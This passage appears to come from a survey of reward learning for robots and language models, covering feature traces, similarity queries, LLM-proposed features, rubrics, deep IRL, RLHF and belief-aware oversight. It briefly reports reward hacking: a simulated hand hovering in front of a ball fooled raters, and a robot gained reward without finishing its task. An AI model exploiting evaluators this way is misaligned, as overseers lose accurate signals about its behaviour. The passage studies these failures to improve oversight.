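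People may also know which feature is missing but not how to teach it. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort, which may be too abstract. Someone who finds a robot unsettling may be reacting to its speed, its distance and the direction it comes from, so it is hard to see where a trace of "discomfort" should start. Hard constraints are also awkward to teach. If a robot must never cross a certain line, the feature jumps at the line and has no gradual decline for a trace to follow. The researchers suggest that the robot could propose informative starting points for the traces, or that people could combine traces with other kinds of input.

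For some abstract qualities, a designer may know the relevant dimensions but not how people's words relate to them. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* describes a project on emotions that uses three dimensions from social psychology: valence (how pleasant a feeling is), arousal and dominance. The robot learns to place words such as "happy" and "sad" in this space, so feedback about one emotion also helps it with the others, including some that were not in its training data. This approach depends on psychologists having already found suitable dimensions, and they may not have found any for what makes a particular owner uneasy.

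A badly taught feature can also make the reward worse. FERL adds whatever feature the network learns, and Bobu and colleagues leave open how a robot should decide whether to accept it. One of their suggestions is to check whether the expanded list of features explains the person's original feedback. Another is to show her the feature, or some behaviour based on it, and let her decide.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

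Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, doubt that people can always break down what they care about into features to teach one at a time. In their method, Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning, a person sees three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. They assume that two trajectories seem alike to her if they match on everything she cares about, even if the arm moves quite differently. For example, she might pair two trajectories that stay low and far from the laptop, although one passes it on the left and the other on the right.

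A neural network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, six in the simulations, and the squared distance d between two lists represents how different the trajectories are. Suppose the person pairs trajectories A and B and leaves out C. Training then minimises the sum of two terms:

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + m, 0) + max(d(B, A) − d(B, C) + m, 0)

The margin m is how much closer A and B should be to each other than to C. Suppose m = 1, d(A, B) = 1, d(A, C) = 4 and d(B, C) = 1.5. The first term is 0, because A is closer to B than to C by more than m. The second is 0.5, so training will move B closer to A, further from C, or both.

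The questions do not ask what the person prefers, so the robot can use the same representation to learn several rewards. Bobu and colleagues describe an owner who normally wants the mug away from her laptop, but wants a small espresso placed close to it to keep the rest of the table clear. Both wishes depend on the distance to the laptop. If the representation captures that distance, the robot needs further feedback, such as comparisons, only to learn what she wants on each occasion.

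In simulation, a program answered the similarity questions using four known features. For the robot arm, each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers. With 1,000 answers, the rewards learned from SIRL's representation predicted new choices better than those from any alternative tested. With 100 answers, the version that performed best with 1,000 was no better than chance.

Another result of the simulation supports teaching features separately. Several of the alternatives learned their representation from ordinary preference comparisons, and they often did worse than an untrained network with random weights. Bobu and colleagues suggest that comparisons teach a network features that correlate with the preferences in the training data but don't cause them, which can bias the representation enough to make it worse than an untrained one.

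Ten people, most of them with a technical background, later answered 100 similarity questions each about a simulated robot arm, and the researchers pooled the answers. The resulting representation predicted the two true features, height above the table and laptop distance, twice as well as a random one. It also improved the rewards the robot learned for individual people, including people whose answers the researchers had left out of training. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Pooling divides the questions among many people, but it works better for features that many people share than for one that matters to a single household.

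Some participants had trouble when both features varied. If A and B match in height while A and C match in laptop distance, the person has to decide which match matters more, so her answer is partly a preference. The researchers also described both features beforehand, so participants didn't have to discover them. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" the participants' representations. The study therefore doesn't show whether similarity questions can reveal a feature that a person cares about but cannot name. That is the case in which these questions would have the greatest advantage over feature traces.

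### Asking about the features on the list

A person who can name the features can also answer questions about them directly. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use the example of someone choosing between two mushrooms. Her choice shows which mushroom she prefers, but not whether she chose it for its colour, shape or weight. Peng and colleagues also ask her which mushroom has the better colour, which has the better size, and so on. The learner then fits its reward to the feature answers and the overall choices together, and a parameter between 0 and 1 sets their relative weight.

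This works only if the overall reward is a sum of separate rewards for the features. That condition fails in an example from Peng and colleagues, where someone prefers a football to a basketball but doesn't otherwise care about the bounciness, colour or size of balls.

People also describe in words which features were important to a choice. If someone leaves a feature out, the learner infers that it did not matter and creates new comparisons by swapping its values between the two options. In one example, a person prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ to ⟨10, 2⟩ and mentions only the first number, which might stand for poison. The learner then adds a comparison in which the person prefers ⟨0, 2⟩ to ⟨10, 1⟩. With five unmentioned features, one answer can produce 31 extra comparisons, one for each possible combination of swaps. In tests on mushroom foraging and flight booking, the combined method needed fewer comparisons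 to reach an accurate reward than learning from overall choices alone, and a user study found no significant increase in effort.

However, people may leave out a feature that matters to them. Suppose the owner of the coffee robot prefers a path that is both lower and further from the laptop, but mentions only the laptop because it matters more to her. The learner adds a copy of the comparison in which the preferred path is now the higher one. The copy may well be correct, since she would accept some extra height to protect the laptop. But the original comparison is evidence that she likes low paths, and the copy is equally strong evidence that she likes high ones, so together they move the weight on height towards zero. The learner has treated a feature she cares about but didn't mention as irrelevant, and it needs other answers in which she mentions height to correct the mistake.

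The follow-up questions in the 2026 papers by Merker and colleagues could also help, because a robot that gives height a low weight could ask the owner about height before concluding that the owner doesn't care about it.

All of these questions concern features already on the list, so they cannot replace a feature trace when laptop distance is missing. But they make a long list less of a problem, because people can help the robot tell relevant features from irrelevant ones.

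## Features proposed by language models or extracted from preference data

Feature traces require a lot of effort from people, who have to realise what the robot is missing and then demonstrate it several times. In newer methods, a language model can guess the missing feature from a demonstration, or an algorithm can extract features from thousands of recorded choices. People still supply the preferences, and they can check the features afterwards.

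### Guessing the feature behind a demonstration

Suppose the coffee robot has a feature for height but none for laptops, and its owner demonstrates a path around her laptop. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ALGAE, a method that first computes the best path under the robot's current reward. Here, that path runs straight over the laptop. ALGAE then gives both paths to the language model GPT-4o, with the owner's marked as correct and the robot's as incorrect, along with a description of the task, the positions of objects and the robot's existing features. GPT-4o must name one new feature that explains what the demonstration did better, such as distance to the laptop, and then write code that computes it from the raw state.

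ALGAE adds this feature to the list, relearns all the weights from the demonstrations with the Boltzmann model, and plans a new path. If the new path still differs too much from the demonstration, ALGAE repeats the cycle. In a simulation where a robot arm's reward was missing both the laptop distance and cup orientation features, the reward improved from one round to the next.

In the main tests, the arm lacked one feature. After training, the researchers moved either the goal or the relevant object and scored the robot's new path from 0 (the worst available) to 1 (the best). These are the average scores when the missing feature was laptop distance:

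| Method | Goal moved | Laptop moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALGAE | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Language model proposes features and weights, without demonstrations | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Language model proposes all features at once | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward learned from the raw state | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Random path | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Without a demonstration to explain, the language model tended to propose many irrelevant features. However, ALGAE's lead did not hold when the missing feature was distance to a person. In that case it scored 0.66 and 0.53, about the same as the language model that proposed both features and weights.

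Peng and colleagues also tried ALGAE on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using three demonstrations per task. In one task the robot had to throw away a wet rag without dripping on a textbook, and in another it had to water a plant from the height its user preferred. ALGAE beat the language model working alone by a wider margin than in simulation. The room was cluttered, and the language model's rewards included the robot's position relative to every object.

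The simulated tests made the features fairly easy to guess. The prompt for the arm gave the positions of only a person, a laptop and the tabletop, so GPT-4o had few candidates to choose from. ALGAE also decided when to stop by comparing the two paths on the true features, which a robot in someone's home would not have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could instead judge whether the robot now behaves as desired, but they did not test this.

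### Marking what an instruction makes relevant

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) keeps the raw state for a similar coffee task and uses language to select the relevant parts. The state has 19 numbers: 3 for the position of the robot's hand, 9 for its rotation, 3 each for the positions of a person and a laptop, and 1 for the height of the table. Each demonstration comes with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o uses the instruction to produce a mask, which marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For the laptop instruction, a correct mask marks the 6 numbers for the positions of the hand and the laptop as relevant and the other 13 as irrelevant.

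Earlier methods give the reward network both the instruction and the state, and train it to make the demonstrations probable under the Boltzmann model. This objective does not discourage the network from using the hand's rotation when the instruction is about the laptop, so it may learn the hand's tilt instead of its distance from the laptop. A network trained on a few feature traces can make the same mistake.

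Masked IRL adds a penalty for using irrelevant numbers. Let r(s | ℓ) be the reward of state s under instruction ℓ, let mⱼ be the mask's value for the j-th number, and let s⁽ʲ⁾ be the same state after random noise between 0 and 1 has changed only that number. The masking loss is the average over all demonstrations of

L_mask = Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

and training minimises

L_IRL + λ × L_mask

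where L_IRL is the usual loss for fitting the demonstrations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the network gives a state a reward of 1.4, and changing one rotation entry lowers this to 1.1. Rotation is irrelevant to the instruction, so this entry adds 0.3 to the masking loss. Changing the laptop's position adds nothing, however much the reward moves, because its mask value is 1.

A simpler approach is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero before they reach the network. Hwang and colleagues found that, with perfect masks, this also beat merely feeding in the instruction. It did badly with GPT-4o's masks, because the network cannot use a number that the mask wrongly removes. The penalty only discourages the use of such a number, so the demonstrations can still outweigh the penalty. Masked IRL also needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative.

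People often give vague instructions, such as "Stay away". To interpret them, Masked IRL borrows ALGAE's idea of a contrast, giving GPT-5 the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points and asking what the person meant. In a test with six simple preferences, the resulting list of interpretations included the right one 76.4% of the time. With vague instructions, 53% of the numbers that GPT-4o marked as relevant actually were. This rose to 71% after GPT-5 clarified the instructions, compared with 79% when the instructions were clear from the start. But clarification lowered the share of relevant numbers that the mask kept from 91% to 88%.

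That second figure matters because a wrong zero in the mask trains the network to ignore something the person cares about. An incomplete instruction can cause the same error. If the owner asks the robot to stay away from the laptop and takes for granted that the cup must stay upright, a mask based on her words marks rotation as irrelevant. The masking loss then trains the network to ignore rotation, even though her demonstrations may all have kept the cup upright.

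### Compressing choices into written principles

Reward models for language models usually have no feature list, but the comparisons used to train them still contain information about what people like. Several methods are designed to describe these preferences in words.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct people's choices. The name refers to Constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles and a language model applies them. The algorithm has five steps:

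1. A language model sees two answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison and reports which answer it favours, or that it does not apply.
5. The algorithm discards principles that do not help to reconstruct the choices or that apply to less than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the others by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few.

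The researchers tested the principles on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. They extracted principles from 65 comparisons and used them to predict 65 others. GPT-4o did about as well with the principles as without them, since its choices already matched most of the human ones. To find out whether the principles carried any information, the researchers reversed all the human choices and ran the algorithm again. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with them. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so their value depends on the model that applies them.

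Removing steps 4 and 5 lowered performance on every dataset, which suggests that many of the explanations a language model proposes for a single choice do not explain other choices.

The algorithm found several biases without being given a list to look for. One principle was to select the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched 57% of choices on Chatbot Arena, a website (later renamed LMArena) where visitors compare chatbots, and 58% in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people from many countries and 21 language models. A principle favouring numbered lists applied to only 12% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval, but matched 73% of the choices in those.

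### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model has to propose a principle before the algorithm can test it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm instead first finds recurring differences between answers, and a language model then names them.

The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The result describes how the two answers differ, but its individual numbers have no clear meaning. To get numbers that are easier to interpret, the method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that converts the difference into a list of 32 entries and then tries to reconstruct the difference from that list. On average, only four entries are nonzero for a given pair. With so few available,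 the network reconstructs the difference best if each entry stands for a contrast that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer using emojis and the other not. The entry's sign indicates which answer has more of the feature.

Next, a language model looks at five pairs for which an entry is large and describes how the answers differ. Another model applies this description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues discard the entry if the results don't correlate significantly with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 entries passed. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, only about 5 did.

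Finally, the method estimates how each feature affects people's choices when the answers are equally long. Movva and colleagues applied it to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table lists some of the features they found and how much each changes an answer's chance of being chosen.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
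| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability and eco-friendly options | −34 |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC is the probability that a method scores a random pair in which the first answer won higher than a random pair in which the second won, so guessing would achieve 0.5. A reward model that the researchers trained on the same data reached 0.766, so the sparse features captured about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

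Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten features per dataset from each method. After controlling for length and the other features from the same method, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted choices, as did 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Those principles also missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena.

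Sparse autoencoders can also be part of the reward model itself. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes such a model. One of its features is for ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

### Learning rubrics

A rubric is a list of written criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical coherence, that a language model uses to judge answers. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, learn a rubric from comparisons of answers without training a network. For each comparison, a language model writes criteria that would explain the choice. A judge, also a language model, applies them to the two answers. If the judge picks the answer that was not preferred, the first model revises the criteria and tries again, up to a set number of times.

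This produces a large pool of overlapping criteria. To shorten it, the method turns each criterion into an embedding and selects a set R with a high coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε² × |R|))

The columns of E are the embeddings, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance. The determinant is larger when the embeddings point in more varied directions. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and ε² is 0.5. A single criterion then has a coding rate of ½ log 3, or 0.55. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.55, while adding one whose embedding is at right angles to the first raises it to ½ log 4, or 0.69. The algorithm keeps adding whichever criterion raises the rate most and stops when the gain becomes too small.

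After 70 comparisons, the set had stabilised at about 60 criteria, which the method sorted under five headings. With this rubric, the small language model Qwen3-8B chose correctly in 80.9% of cases on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. A reward model based on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million comparisons reached 78.2%.

Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences can be compressed into very little data. But the rubric contributed less to the result than this comparison suggests. Qwen3-8B already scored about 74% without the rubric, which added 6.5 points. Most of the judge's information about good answers came from its earlier training, and the 70 comparisons helped it apply that information.

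Methods from 2026 change how rubrics are made or used. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) generates a new rubric for each prompt and trains both the rubric writer and the judge to predict people's choices. *CDRRM* (2026) criticises earlier rubrics as too coarse and repetitive, and derives criteria from contrasts between answers. *C2* (2026) addresses bad rubrics by training on both helpful and misleading ones. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 78.5% on its benchmarks, matching a comparison system that used rubrics from a model four times the size. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the approach to image generation. A judge compares two outputs using the learned rubric, then gives the better one a fixed reward and the other a fixed penalty.

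### Preferences that few people share

Language models are good at proposing features that people usually care about, but are less reliable when someone cares about something else. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only if the language model's priors match the desired behaviour. Suppose the owner steers the mug around a patch of wet varnish on the table. The varnish isn't in the robot's list of objects, so GPT-4o might infer that she is avoiding the laptop. The next demonstration may contradict this, but GPT-4o would still be guessing from the same list. ALGAE also never removes a feature, so wrong guesses can still serve as spurious explanations of the demonstrations.

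Methods that extract features from data don't need anyone to think of the features first, but they can still miss rare ones. Inverse Constitutional AI's 10% threshold removes principles that seldom apply. The sparse autoencoder is limited to 32 features by default. When Movva and colleagues allowed 128 on Community Alignment, they found 72 distinct features instead of 24. They kept the default at 32 partly because allowing 128 did not improve predictions across the datasets. But a feature that matters a great deal to a few people would hardly change average accuracy.

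These methods also cannot find a feature that never varies between the options. If both answers to every question reflect secular values, no method can learn from people's choices whether they prefer religious ones, just as it cannot learn whether people mind tilting the cup by comparing two paths that both keep it upright. The answers people choose between therefore limit which features can be found. The answers in PRISM come from 21 models and differ mostly in style and in whether they engage with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each question, meant to reflect diverse values, so they differ more in content.

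Even a feature on the list can have the wrong weight for a minority of people. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers an answer's win rate by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of people prefer paragraphs. Learning a separate weight for each person improved predictions slightly. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) gives more support for shared lists, finding that a fairly small set of preferences accounts for much of the variation between people. A list of those preferences would serve most users well, but it would not help someone who cares about a feature missing from it, such as the owner with the wet varnish.

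### Features that people would not endorse

People in Community Alignment showed a strong tendency to reject answers that brought up sustainability. Movva and colleagues read the answers and concluded that people rejected the sustainability advice because it had nothing to do with the question. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the people who made the choices described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even when someone asks about it.

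The preference for long answers is also ambiguous, because people may have chosen them for the extra information, and the description "overly lengthy" came from the language model. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles correlate with choices but may not be the reasons for them, and that different lists of principles may fit the same data equally well. Labels from sparse autoencoders can be even less plausible as reasons. In a test on questions about truthfulness, the ten most prominent features in *SparseRM* (2025) included "WRONG, untrue remarks" but also "Concluding or summarizing statements".

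People's stated values are also an incomplete guide to their ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 participants stated how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them before rating 29,347 answers. Length, formatting and refusal language were not among the seven, but they were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as measures of those seven qualities were. This is good evidence that a list written in advance leaves out things that influence choices. It does not settle whether a reward should include them, since people might reject some of these influences if they noticed them.

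### Checking and revising the list

One safeguard is to have people read the features before a machine uses them. Findeis and colleagues recommend this for their principles, which users can also edit. Movva and colleagues show how a judgement about one feature can change a reward model. They found that LMArena's voters often preferred an unsafe answer to a correct refusal, and reversed the choices in the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data chose correctly in 46% of a benchmark's safety tests, up from 9%, and did about as well as before on the other tests. However, the researchers overrode the choices of most voters, so this method requires someone to decide whose judgement to follow when people disagree about a feature.

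People may also give better information when they comment on particular answers. Chen and colleagues found that participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings, while those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. In Community Alignment, 60% of the reasons people wrote for their choices matched at least one of the four features active for that pair, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. A learner could therefore propose a feature and check it against what the person has said. A related paper, *From Weights to Words* (2026), expresses a preference model's inferences in language that people can edit.

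A language model can correct an incomplete list of features by proposing changes repeatedly. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) uses a model to judge from video whether a robot has completed its task. With its original instruction, the model often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up a nut it was meant to fit onto a peg. A robot trained on these judgments collected plenty of reward without ever finishing the task. A second model therefore receives some of these errors and rewrites the instruction. The algorithm keeps the new version if it agrees better with a person's labels on 3 to 20 demonstrations.

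This kind of search can also settle on an instruction that never counts anything as a success. Gumbsch and colleagues score an instruction by the share of failures it recognises plus 0.01 times the share of successes it recognises, because false reports of success do the most damage. Such an instruction therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search rarely recovers once it finds one, so the researchers run it several times from different starting points.

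A list of criteria that was adequate at first may also become incomplete as the language model learns new behaviour. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore adds criteria during training by comparing the model's latest answers. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone.

During revision, human labels can expose a bad guess, but if the language model never proposes wet varnish as a feature, the owner has to add it herself. She can do so in a sentence if she knows why she steered around that part of the table. If she can't explain it, a feature trace may still work, provided the robot's raw state contains enough information to locate the wet patch.

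## The second view: learn the reward directly from raw data

A network that takes the robot's camera images as input doesn't need anyone to propose wet varnish as a feature. If the patch is visible in them, training can lower the reward of paths that cross it.

A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function of its input, so unlike a fixed list of features, it can represent rewards that no designer thought of. The reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on full answers predicted people's choices better than their list of sparse features did. Switching to a network pretrained on more text or video also usually gives the reward a better representation to build on, whereas a hand-made list changes only when a designer edits it.

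### Learning from demonstrated paths

Deep IRL keeps the Boltzmann model but replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which computes a reward for each state. R(τ) is the sum of these rewards along a path, and θ now stands for all the network's parameters. With β = 1, the log-probability of a demonstration τ_d is

log P(τ_d) = R(τ_d) − log Σ exp(R(τ′))

Training changes θ in the direction that increases this quantity fastest, which is its gradient:

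∇ log P(τ_d) = ∇R(τ_d) − Σ P(τ′) × ∇R(τ′)

The first term raises the reward of the demonstrated path. The second lowers the reward of every path in proportion to that path's probability under the current reward.

Suppose there are only two paths, and an untrained network gives path A a reward of 1 and path B a reward of 2. The model assigns a 27% probability to the owner taking path A. If she demonstrates A, the update raises A's reward with a strength of 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 and lowers B's with the same strength. Once A's reward is 3 higher than B's, both strengths fall to about 0.05. With a linear reward, ∇R(τ) is the list of feature totals, so the same rule makes the learner match the demonstrator's totals.

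The hard part is computing the sum over all paths. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) uses small grids, where a program can calculate how often an agent following the current reward would visit each cell. A robot arm has far too many possible paths for that. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) estimates the sum from a sample of paths, drawn from a controller that is repeatedly retrained on the current reward.

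### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons avoid this sum, because the person chooses from only two options. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and trained a network to predict which clip they would prefer. The loss has the same form as FERL's ordering loss, with the total rewards of a preferred clip τ₊ and a rejected clip τ₋ in place of feature values:

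L = −log σ(R(τ₊) − R(τ₋)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Each training step raises the reward of the preferred clip and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the network ranked the clips incorrectly.

Developers of language models still use this loss. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard process. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. They then train a reward model on comparisons of answers to the same prompt, and use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher. Unlike in 2017, the reward model now usually starts as a pretrained language model, which turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and a small added component converts this list into a score. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), applies the same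 kind of loss to the language model's own probabilities and needs no separate reward model.

The idea behind deep IRL is also still in use. Zeng and colleagues apply it to language models. The demonstrations are good answers, and the method searches for a reward that makes those answers probable.

### One network for demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

Mehta and Losey train a single reward network on all three kinds of feedback, without any features. The network is small, with two hidden layers, and gives each state a score between −1 and 1. If a designer has some features, the network can take them as inputs alongside the raw state.

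The method turns demonstrations and corrections into comparisons, and uses feedback that is already a comparison directly. For a demonstration, it makes copies of the path with smooth random deformations and trains the network to score the original above each copy. A correction covers only part of a path, so the network learns to score the corrected part above both the robot's original movement and deformed copies of the correction. The method then adds the losses for the three types of feedback, which all have the same form as the one above.

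The robot can also ask its owner to compare two paths. To choose them, it trains three copies of the network on the same feedback and looks for a pair on which the copies make confident but conflicting predictions. Suppose two copies predict a 90% chance that the owner will prefer path A, and the third predicts 10%. The owner's answer would then give about 0.48 bits of information on average. If all three predict 90%, or all three predict 50%, the answer gives no information, because it wouldn't favour one copy over another.

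Many earlier methods used reinforcement learning to turn a learned reward into behaviour, but its trial and error is slow and possibly unsafe when a person is touching the robot. Mehta and Losey instead use an optimiser to find the path with the highest average reward across the three copies.

They tested the method on a simulated seven-jointed arm carrying a cup of coffee. In one task the cup had to stay close to the table, and in the other it had to avoid passing over a laptop. Fifteen simulated people each gave six pieces of feedback. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to significantly better paths than six pieces of only one or two kinds. The combination also beat three methods that learn without features, including an adversarial form of IRL. It performed about as well as a method, based on Jeon and colleagues' framework, that was given all the relevant features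 in advance.

That last result is encouraging, but each task involved a single preference, and the simulated people knew their own reward function and gave feedback designed to optimise it. Deformed copies also provide limited information. If the owner's path passes 40 cm from the laptop and the copies stray only a few centimetres from that path, none of them goes over the laptop. The network then has to extrapolate to paths that do, unless a correction or comparison covers them. The designer controls how far the copies stray by choosing a noise level.

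### Starting from a pretrained model

A network trained from scratch for one task has to learn both what a laptop looks like and how its owner feels about it. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) start instead from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a pretrained model that takes images and text as input. Their reward model, *ROBOMETER*, takes a written instruction and a video of a robot. At each frame, it estimates the task's progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and whether the robot has succeeded. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the robot carrying out the instruction better.

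Progress labels are easy to produce for expert demonstrations. Liang and colleagues assume that progress rises evenly, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5 and the last gets 1. A failed attempt has no such obvious label, since the robot may pick up a cup, drop it and pick it up again. Earlier models of this kind therefore made little use of failures. ROBOMETER learns from them through comparisons, which a program constructs in three ways:

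- It pairs a success with a failure, or a more complete attempt with a less complete one, on the same instruction.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks and prefers the one that matches the instruction. The other video gets a progress of 0 throughout.
- It pairs an expert video with a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, so that progress falls.

Nobody has to judge these pairs one by one. Training minimises the sum of three losses, one each for the comparisons, progress and success.

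The training set, RBM-1M, has more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people, simulations and many failed attempts. Liang and colleagues tested the model on existing benchmarks and on new recordings from six unfamiliar scenes at three institutions. On average, its rankings of behaviour had a 14% higher rank correlation than those of the leading earlier models, and it was 32% better in relative terms at telling successes from poorer attempts. In several applications, robots trained with its help succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

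These tests measure whether a robot did what the instruction asked. Suppose two expert videos show a robot putting a mug on a table, and in one the mug passes over a laptop. Both videos get the same progress labels, rising from 0 to 1, even though one route is safer. An owner who wants the mug kept away from her laptop would have to say so in the instruction or give further feedback.

Reward models for text learn from judgements of quality, which can reflect many more kinds of preference. For example, Xie and colleagues used a model trained on 26 million pairs of answers for comparison. The benchmark for this model, RewardBench2, measures agreement with widely shared standards for a good answer, so a good score does not show how well the model would serve someone with unusual preferences.

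### When nobody has to name the features

Raw data can contain more than the person giving feedback noticed. In an early experiment by Amodei and colleagues, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because they thought it was holding the ball. A network given the true positions would learn from this feedback that hovering in front of the ball is good.

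Lang and Forré (2025) address this problem in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume that a person judges behaviour through her own set of features, which they call her ontology. Let h(τ) list how strongly each feature is really present in trajectory τ, and b(o) how strongly she believes it is present after seeing o, which may be a video or only part of the trajectory. If θ lists how much she values each feature, then

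true value of τ = θ · h(τ)

feedback on o = θ · b(o)

The learner observes the feedback and wants to know the true value. If it knows h and b, it only has to find θ. In one of the paper's examples, a child called Alice rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
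| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only one set of values fits these ratings: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The learner can now predict how much Alice would like any other story.

In another example, someone reviews four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. She believes none of the code is vulnerable, so her feedback is consistent with any value for vulnerabilities, even a positive one. Adding a fifth piece whose vulnerability she notices solves the problem, even if she still misses the first one, as long as the learner models her as having missed it.

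Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the true value of every trajectory if each h(τ) is a weighted sum of the beliefs b(o) that the person formed about what she saw. She doesn't have to judge everything correctly, but any feature that can affect the true value must appear somewhere in her beliefs.

So far the learner needs a list of her features. Lang and Forré show that a learned representation can replace the list if a fixed linear formula would convert it into her features. Suppose a network describes each trajectory with three numbers, u, v and w, and that laptop distance happens to equal 2u − w and uprightness happens to equal v. If the owner's reward is 2 × laptop distance + 0.5 × uprightness, it is also

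4u + 0.5v − 2w

The learner can find the weights 4, 0.5 and −2 from her feedback without knowing that 2u − w is the laptop distance. There has to be a formula that computes laptop distance from the raw data, but nobody has to supply it.

The representation also needs a second version that describes the person's beliefs, and the same formula must convert this version into those beliefs. If her beliefs vary enough to satisfy the earlier condition within the learned representation, any weights that fit her feedback give every trajectory its true value.

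Lang and Forré suggest using a large pretrained model to describe the full trajectory and an adapted copy of it to simulate the person's beliefs. The learner would fit the weights to her feedback using the copy, then apply them to the original model's description. They propose three ways to make the copy. If the person's only limitation is that she can't see everything, the same model could be given only what she saw. Otherwise, developers could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training.

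The paper has no experiments, and its assumptions differ in how much support they have:

| Assumption | Current support |
| --- | --- |
| The person's judgement is a weighted sum of her features. | The theory assumes this. Lang and Forré leave non-linear judgements to future work. |
| A linear formula converts the model's representation into her features exactly. | Researchers have found many human concepts in roughly this form inside language models. Nobody has shown that it holds exactly for everything a person cares about. |
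| The same formula converts the simulated beliefs into her real ones. | Untested. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part. |
| She sees enough variety. | This depends on the data, and developers could check it within the learned representation. |
| Her feedback gives exact values. | Comparisons reveal only differences in value, and the guarantee then fails for typical pretrained models. |

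The second assumption also requires a very capable model. In Lang and Forré's example, a person may care whether a proof is correct, but no formula can extract correctness from a model that can't distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones.

### Many rewards fit the same data

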